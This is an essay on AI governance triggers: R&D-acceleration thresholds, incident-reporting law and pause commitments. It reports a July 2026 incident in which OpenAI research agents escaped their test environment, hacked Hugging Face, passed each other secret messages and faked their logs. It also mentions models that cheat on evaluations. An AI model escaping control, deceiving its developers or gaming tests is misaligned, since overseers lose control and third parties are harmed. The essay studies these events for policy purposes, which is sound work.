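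Anthropic had partly allowed for this weakness. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required it to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The company took much of the required action without first determining whether a model had crossed the threshold, as it had with its biological safeguards in May 2025.

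### Replacing a researcher and speeding up research

A model can meet the criterion "could replace a junior researcher" without meeting "doubles the rate of progress", and vice versa. Suppose junior researchers' work takes up 20 percent of the time needed for a project, and a new model does all of it instantly. The project still takes 80 percent as long as before, so progress is only 1.25 times as fast.

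Now suppose a different model does 90 percent of everyone's work ten times as fast, but people must still do the remaining 10 percent. A project that took 100 days now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so research is more than five times as fast. Yet the model cannot fully replace anybody, because every job includes some work it can't do.

METR raised the second possibility as an objection to Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6. Progress could accelerate massively without full automation if AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, and a survey about replacing junior staff would not detect this.

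Productivity is also different from progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the median heavy user estimated that the model had doubled their productivity. Even if those estimates were right, experiments still need chips, and a researcher who writes code twice as fast may just wait longer to use them. This is why Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its pace.

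The pace criterion is closer to the original worry that dangerous abilities would arrive too fast. The replacement criterion is easier to test on a particular model before release, and would probably give earlier warning if junior work were automated first. Using the pace criterion alone would have made the policy depend entirely on trends. Anthropic kept a version of the replacement criterion, but it requires replacing the entire research staff, which is so demanding that the pace criterion is likely to be met first.

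### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also combine the two ideas.

| Developer | Criterion based on researchers' work | Criterion based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
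| Google DeepMind | Fully automates the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same cost | Has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 |

OpenAI's pace criterion is much stricter than the others. If a new generation took 20 weeks in 2024, cutting that to 10 would double the pace, which is Google DeepMind's example of a substantial acceleration and roughly what Anthropic requires. OpenAI's criterion would require cutting it to four weeks. A high bar is understandable, because OpenAI has promised to halt development at Critical, but research could run at four times its 2024 speed without meeting the pace criterion for that level.

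OpenAI's High level is easier to reach and harder to measure. A direct test would give some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then compare their results. This would be expensive, and "mid-career" engineers vary widely. The fixed comparison with 2024 helps, though, as the 2021 baseline does for biology.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro reached neither of the company's research thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High for self-improvement, though it treated the model as High in cybersecurity. These findings don't apply to the much stronger models that both companies have since released.

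### Testing for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues base their common minimum threshold for AI research on the observed rate of progress. An evaluator would measure AI progress on a numerical scale, estimate the baseline trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. Anyone with the scores could repeat the calculation without asking employees for their impressions of the model.

One possible scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining the results of many benchmarks. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Doubling that rate would mean about 28 points a year. Suppose, for example, that the best model scores 150 when the rate doubles.

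| Months after the change | Score on the old trend | Score at the doubled rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 3 | 153.5 | 157 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 157 | 164 | 7 |
| 12 | 164 | 178 | 14 |

If individual models' scores typically differ from the trend line by about 3 points, an evaluator might wait for a model to score 6 points above the old trend before declaring a break. If the rate of progress doubled, a typical model would reach that margin after about five months. Requiring only 3 points would halve the wait, but about one model in six would then exceed the threshold even if the trend hadn't changed. If progress sped up to only one and a half times the old rate, a typical model would take about ten months to reach the 6-point margin.

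The delay is even longer because a released model reflects research done earlier. If faster research takes four months to show up in a released model, the evaluator in the example detects the doubling nine months after it began. By then the company has done research that would have taken 18 months at the old pace and, unless it imposes a waiting period, has been using the resulting models to do more research.

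In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record of 169, and reported that this beat the earlier trend. At the old rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. The jump could be part of a lasting acceleration or the result of one unusually good model, and only later releases can show which.

If AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, the baseline trend is too steep and a true doubling will look smaller. The test also can't show whether AI or something else, such as a large purchase of chips, caused a break in the trend. The scale may become unreliable as models saturate the benchmarks behind it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's review of public models, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to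 measure. Pretraining loss, which has been falling faster since early 2026, is a possible alternative measure.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR ran a test close to this one at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

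Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A year of data from inside the company was enough to show that progress had probably accelerated, but not whether its pace had doubled.

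METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. If that guess is right and the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.18, so the actual rate is only about 1.6 times as fast, well short of the threshold even though it is nearly double the historical rate.

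The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster, though the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy. The company published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators ongoing access. The share of research done by AI is worth knowing, but it could reach 90 percent without doubling the rate of progress if the other 10 percent limited the overall speed.

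### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

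On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for investors that it had concluded it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this prospectus with two earlier versions. In October Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. In the November version it based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

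Both statements can be true, because the policy refers to a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". That wording partly solves the problem of late detection. If the policy had required a statistically clear doubling, Anthropic could have cited METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as grounds to wait for several more models. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than a score. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that it redacted forecasts of this kind.

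The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's assessment as showing no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He argues that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

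Once the threshold is met, Anthropic must complete ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also test its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them, and publish its progress subject to external review. None of this requires the company to slow its research. GovAI notes that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the current version, the duty to delay depends largely on what competitors are doing.

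A gap in the wording makes even some of these duties uncertain. Anthropic's detailed rules on external review and its promises about delay apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the research threshold. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold as a company, but judged that its newest released model had not. The threshold is defined partly by a rate of progress, while the duties apply to individual models, and the rate can double before anyone can identify which model is responsible.

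### Measuring research judgment directly

A test of research skill could give earlier warning than a trend in finished models. An evaluator could give AI models and human experts the same open-ended research problems. Each participant would design experiments and draw conclusions, but the same coding agent would run all the experiments, so a model couldn't score better just by being a better programmer.

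The score could be the number of equally costly experiments that a model and the best expert each needed to reach an equally good answer. If the expert needed 200 and the model needed 100, the model would be twice as efficient. If models' efficiency doubled every six months, they would have matched the best expert six months earlier, and an evaluator who tested each new model could have anticipated this result.

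Such a test would cover deciding what to try next, the part of research that METR had imagined people keeping. It would also concern computing power, which faster programming can't replace. If a shortage of chips limits a company's progress, a model that learns as much from half as many experiments eases that limit.

The test still wouldn't measure how much faster a company's research is going. Each problem would have to be small enough for a person to attempt and a tester to score, and choosing a research programme that may take a year to produce results could be a different skill. Twice the efficiency on these problems would double a company's progress only if experiments of this kind were the main constraint and staff let the model choose them. As an early-warning level, though, the test would have advantages over both a staff survey and a trend line, because a company could run it on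 an internal model before using the model for research, set the cut-off in advance, and let an outside evaluator repeat it. None of the three companies' thresholds includes a test of this kind.

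## Harms and incidents as legal triggers

Training compute, test scores and the pace of research are all proxies for harm that has not happened yet. Legislators can also attach duties to the harm itself, or to an incident that warns of it. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require developers to report to the authorities when such events occur. A trigger based on actual harm avoids the risk of choosing the wrong proxy, but it may not take effect until people have died.

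### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The amended law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

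The numerical thresholds are easy to apply. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, but 50 deaths are not. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition more than the thresholds do. In Anterola and colleagues' example, the extra ransomware attacks cost $12 billion a year in total but only $4 million each, so none of them would count. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a gang steered a model might not count either, because the cyberattack clause applies only when no human meaningfully supervises the model.

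The AI Act defines "systemic risk" without such figures. The risk must come from the most capable models and significantly affect the European market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A regulator could apply that definition to thousands of small ransomware attacks, but a company cannot tell from it how much harm would qualify.

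### What a developer must report

Under the state laws, the duty to report arises from a "critical safety incident". SB 53 and the RAISE Act define the term identically, as does Illinois's SB 315. Four events qualify:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
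- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. Stealing the weights of even the world's most capable model would not by itself trigger a report. SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term more broadly, so a theft of weights counts if it causes loss of property, even if no one is hurt. The drafters did not use that broader wording for the reporting duty.

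Both states started with broader triggers. Concessions to opponents of California's bill limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The sponsor's office told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this wording with California's, and signed them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

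| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (2026 version) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | Systemic risk, with no figure |
| Reportable incident | The four events above | The same | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |
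| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for deception | The same | Yes, but one death is enough |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

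Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the EU AI Act's requirements. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that developers who sign the code must track, document, report and correct serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release.

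For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states, but the listed penalties for not reporting apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

An outsider would struggle to check whether a company had complied with either state law. The basic report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and it is exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the agencies have no duty to review them.

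### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model left the isolated environment where the company was testing its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents running on the model communicated through an unauthorized channel, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents were largely trying to find answers to the test, and they obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

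The agents' conduct matches two items on the states' list for catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack that no human directed and evaded their developer's control. Only the scale of harm fell short of the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reviewed the reporting clauses within days and concluded that the duty to report arguably did not apply. The table applies the same analysis to New York's earlier wording and to Europe's rules. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so its rows show only how the wording would apply.

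| Definition | Does the July incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of weights, causing death or injury (both states) | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (both states) | No. The damage was far too small |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury (both states) | No. Control failed, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk (both states) | Doubtful |
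| Demonstrable evidence of increased risk (New York, 2025) | Probably |
| Serious harm to infrastructure or property (AI Act) | Doubtful |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (EU Code of Practice) | Probably, if the Act covers the model |

An incident must satisfy every part of the deception clause. The easiest to satisfy is that the behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. Some of the unauthorised communication also began during training, before the test.

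It is less clear whether the agents used deception. Breaking through a barrier subverts a developer's controls but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that they found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception, though the statute does not define the word.

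Arnold and Llerena considered the last part, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. The incident caused limited financial damage and was far less severe than one that kills 50 people, but OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Whether it meets this part depends on the baseline for risk. The incident showed more danger than most people had assumed before July, but perhaps no more than they should have expected from models this good at hacking. SB 53 does not specify a baseline, so either reading is defensible.

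California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Deputy director Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That was 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation.

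In Europe, the case would depend on damage to infrastructure or property. An automated entry in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the event as disruption of critical infrastructure, but the AI Act requires such disruption to be serious and irreversible, which is hard to argue here. The Code of Practice fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Act also may not cover a purely internal model, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

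OpenAI has reported at least one lesser event to the Commission. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send one another messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

### When the clock starts

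A reporting deadline depends on when someone at the company learns enough to trigger it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the incident was reportable and discovery is dated to the tracing on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July under New York's rule and on 4 August under California's.

But in late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". If that had counted as discovering a reportable incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, when the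 agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A quick report could have given officials time to ask questions, but only if the law had covered incidents that had not yet caused serious harm.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception clause requires a company to report only after it has been established that a model was deceptive and how much danger it posed, but an agency needs the report to investigate those questions. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. Deception would be enough to trigger a report but not necessary.

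The obvious drawback is false alarms. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a rule that covered every attempt could overwhelm a small agency with reports. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping the first report brief and reserving heavier duties for narrower categories. That seems right, because under present laws a company reporting a false alarm has to supply little more than a date and a paragraph. With so small a burden, there is little reason to require reports only for death or injury.

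The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI also asked for stricter rules in SB 53 after the incident. New York may be able to act sooner, since its law lets the office in charge consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but its annual review does not cover the definition of an incident.

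### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Legislators can avoid choosing a capability threshold by requiring companies to choose one. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must then comply with the framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's law is similar but requires the description to be "in detail". These laws make voluntary promises enforceable without requiring legislators to know how to measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

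The law does not set a minimum standard for what a company promises. Suppose one company pledges not to release any model that scores above 60 on a test until it has added specified safeguards, while another pledges to "consider appropriate measures" for powerful models. If both release a model that scores 65 and lacks those safeguards, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to write the vaguer pledge.

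An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, required companies to state their requirements specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. The amended law has no such clause. California's legislators at one stage wanted developers to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted California law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, which would reveal this only if the company had defined its threshold clearly.

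OpenAI's frameworks suggest that this incentive may be real. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force. Not For Private Gain argues that the new document is weaker because it lacks the older one's promise to stop development at the Critical level, applies largely to models that OpenAI has released, and states that the company "may" seek outside input where the older framework commits it to working with third parties. If this comparison is accurate, OpenAI faces legal penalties for breaking the weaker promises, while the stronger ones remain voluntary.

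Enforcement also depends on interpreting the company's own words. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it believed it was in compliance, and that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A developer can also change its framework without official approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

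The EU Code of Practice is more demanding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces its measure on risk tiers, the levels of danger that a company defines for each systemic risk it identifies. The company must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other factors, such as the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

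Under the Code's last requirement, a company must always have a threshold that its model has not reached. Once a model has crossed every threshold in a framework, the framework no longer provides any warning, which is roughly what happened to the tests for known biological weapons. In August, OpenAI made a preliminary determination that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical, the higher of its two levels for cyberattacks. If Astra had reached it, a framework with only those two levels would no longer satisfy the Code, and OpenAI would have to define a third.

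"Measurable" is harder to interpret. At a minimum, a company should be able to describe a test and explain how the result would place a model in a tier. The measure does not explicitly require a numerical cut-off, or one that an outsider could apply. METR found that most companies put less emphasis on quantitative benchmarks than xAI and Magic did. In its framework, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Having a panel of experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4 might count as measurement, but the tier is not fully defined unless someone has specified which rating places a model in it. The Commission may have to decide what "measurable" requires. It gained the power to demand documents and evaluate models on 2 August 2026, with a unit of 36 people, according to The Next Web.

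### Leaving the criterion to a regulator

Congress could instead create an agency and let it write the criteria. The newsletter Transformer compared three such proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

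Delegation makes sense when a criterion needs frequent revision. An agency can replace a saturated test far more quickly than Congress can amend a statute, and it can see confidential evidence that legislators cannot. In Kaplow's terms, officials rather than legislators could still give the law its content before companies act. Until they do, a power to block "dangerous" models is about as vague as the promise to stop if AI gets too dangerous, except that officials have the authority to make it specific.

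The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves unclear what a company must do to satisfy the regulator and what finding would justify blocking its model. A company could publish a careful plan and follow it, but still not know whether the regulator would allow its next model.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This has a clear advantage over incident reporting, because the model stays unreleased by default until the government agrees. But someone would still have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough and whether a borderline result is good enough for approval. Some dangers also arise before release. The model that drove the July incident was for internal research, so the requirement would not have applied to it.

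The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would fit the July incident better than the states' definitions do, because Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents had caused it harm, not that 50 people were hurt or that the agents were deceptive. However, a court would need to decide what counts as "unintended" when a developer has deliberately trained a model to hack.

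The draft's most unusual feature is that it lets the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To set a limit, the regulator would have to choose a capability scale, a starting point, a period and whose models count. Suppose it capped growth at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent trend. A company whose top score rose from 150 to 170 in a year would break the cap even if a competitor had already reached 174. If the cap applied only to the best model in the world, the company could catch up freely, but how much the leader could improve would depend on what its competitors had released. The regulator would also have to decide whether to count internal models. If it didn't, a company could comply by delaying releases without slowing its research.

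Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. At 14 points a year, the best models would gain another 21 points in that time. An agency that measured growth from its first day of operation would include those 21 points in its baseline.

### Warning signs that came and went

Some critics think the important triggers have already fired and people failed to notice because nobody had written them down. A 2025 argument for "retroactive if-then commitments" starts from what a sensible person would have written in 2020 about when to pause AI development. One plausible condition is that an AI system shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretends to share its developers' aims. On this view, models have since done this or come close, so companies should act as though they had made the commitment and pause until safety researchers agree on what protections are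 needed and the companies have put them in place.

The argument has some force because people get used to things. Behaviour that would have alarmed researchers in 2020 can become a routine entry in a safety report once several models have shown it without disaster. Writing the condition from an earlier point of view is a way to recover the original reaction.

The objection is that nobody stated the condition precisely, and in most cases nobody stated it at all. Someone writing in 2025 knows what models have done and can choose conditions those models have met. Another writer could compile an equally plausible list from 2020 that no model has satisfied. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" would also fail the clairvoyant test, because it could cover a model that lies in an artificial scenario, one that cheats on a programming task or one that falsifies logs during a real attack, and these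 do not obviously call for the same response. The 2025 argument includes a reply to part of this objection, which is that a pause is warranted when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if there is room for dispute. But with a condition that loose, a false alarm could stop the whole field, and the requirement that researchers agree before work resumes could keep it stopped for years.

Events in 2025 also support the objectors. Companies had written thresholds in advance for models that could help novices make biological weapons, and they responded when they could not rule out that danger. Bengio and colleagues also report that, in the same period, models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. METR found that only some companies' policies covered models that deceive their developers. A written threshold seems to have made a response more likely,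 although biological weapons are also easier to fear.

The July incident weakens the objection, however, because by then SB 53 already required a report when a model deceived its developer and subverted its controls. In that incident, agents escaped their test environment, attacked another company and falsified logs, yet the state maintained that no report was due. The precise condition about deception did not help because the drafters had added a requirement about catastrophic risk that almost nobody could apply.

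A better test of the retroactive argument would use commitments written before the event, such as New York's 2025 wording. The legislature passed it a year before the July incident, so nobody could have tailored it to what the agents did. It would probably have required a report within days, but the state replaced it four months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

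## Conditions for starting and ending a pause

A first incident report takes only a date and a paragraph, but a company can lose months of work to a pause. Companies therefore have more reason to dispute what they promised about a pause, and the word "pause" is vague enough to let them. Anyone who promises or requests a pause has to specify what stops, who stops, what starts the pause, how long it lasts and what ends it. The last two are easy to confuse. A six-month pause ends on a set date, whatever anyone has learned by then, while a pause until a model is safe ends when somebody produces evidence of safety, which might take a week or might never happen.

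*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a scheme from the research centre GovAI, covers nearly all the conditions for starting and ending a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers are told the result and pause related work. The developers analyse the ability, put precautions in place, and resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. The pause needs no fixed length because it ends when there is evidence that they have reached those thresholds.

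### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If developers did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

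The signatories were clear about who should stop, when, and for at least how long, but much less clear about what should stop. "More powerful" could mean training compute, test scores or the range of things a model can do. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so another lab could not have compared its planned run with GPT-4 by compute. GPT-4's test scores were public, but a lab gets its own model's scores only after training it. The signatories also wanted independent experts to audit the protocols, but did not specify whether the pause should continue past six months if the experts were not satisfied.

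No leading developer announced a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's central demand for part of the six months without changing its plans. A lab between large training runs can observe such a pause without giving anything up, and outsiders who see only that no run is under way can't tell whether the lab postponed one.

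In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to the timing more than the wording. He argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling models that can. If he is right, neither six months nor several years would have been enough to produce protocols that met the "reasonable doubt" standard. The objection is weaker against other uses of the time, such as training auditors or writing laws, which depend less on how capable the models are.

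### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had made a different kind of promise in its *Charter* (2018). It would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

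A trigger can be hard to check even if it has a number and a time limit. OpenAI did not specify whose estimate of the chance would count, and two forecasters with the same evidence could put it at 40 percent and 60 percent. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor's project was safety-conscious. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is an obvious candidate, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

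The clause also requires the other project to be ahead. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage by Amodei in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). When one of them has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, the others probably do too, and each can argue that it is as close as the project it is supposed to help. The clause suits a situation where one careful project leads by years. It also would not necessarily stop anything dangerous, because a company that has stopped competing can keep training models for another.

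### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, just within the six months that the letter's signatories had asked for. The policy said that following it implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. This promise had most of the necessary parts. Anthropic would stop training or releasing larger models if a model reached a new level of danger before the safeguards for that level were ready, and the pause would last until those safeguards were in place.

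The second version, from October 2024, was more specific about training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would monitor any other model still in pretraining and pause its training if it became as capable as the first. Anthropic would resume training once it had the required security and had established that this security was sufficient.

In its promise, Anthropic defined the second and third sets of safeguards in detail but intentionally left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood what more capable models would be like. Nobody could have told when a pause at those later levels should end. The question did not arise when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the third set was ready.

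### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. According to GovAI, Anthropic will maintain a few safeguards whatever competitors do, but will adopt the stronger ones it recommends to the industry only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and they cost about the same. The company publishes risk reports. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors are creating similar dangers anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report.

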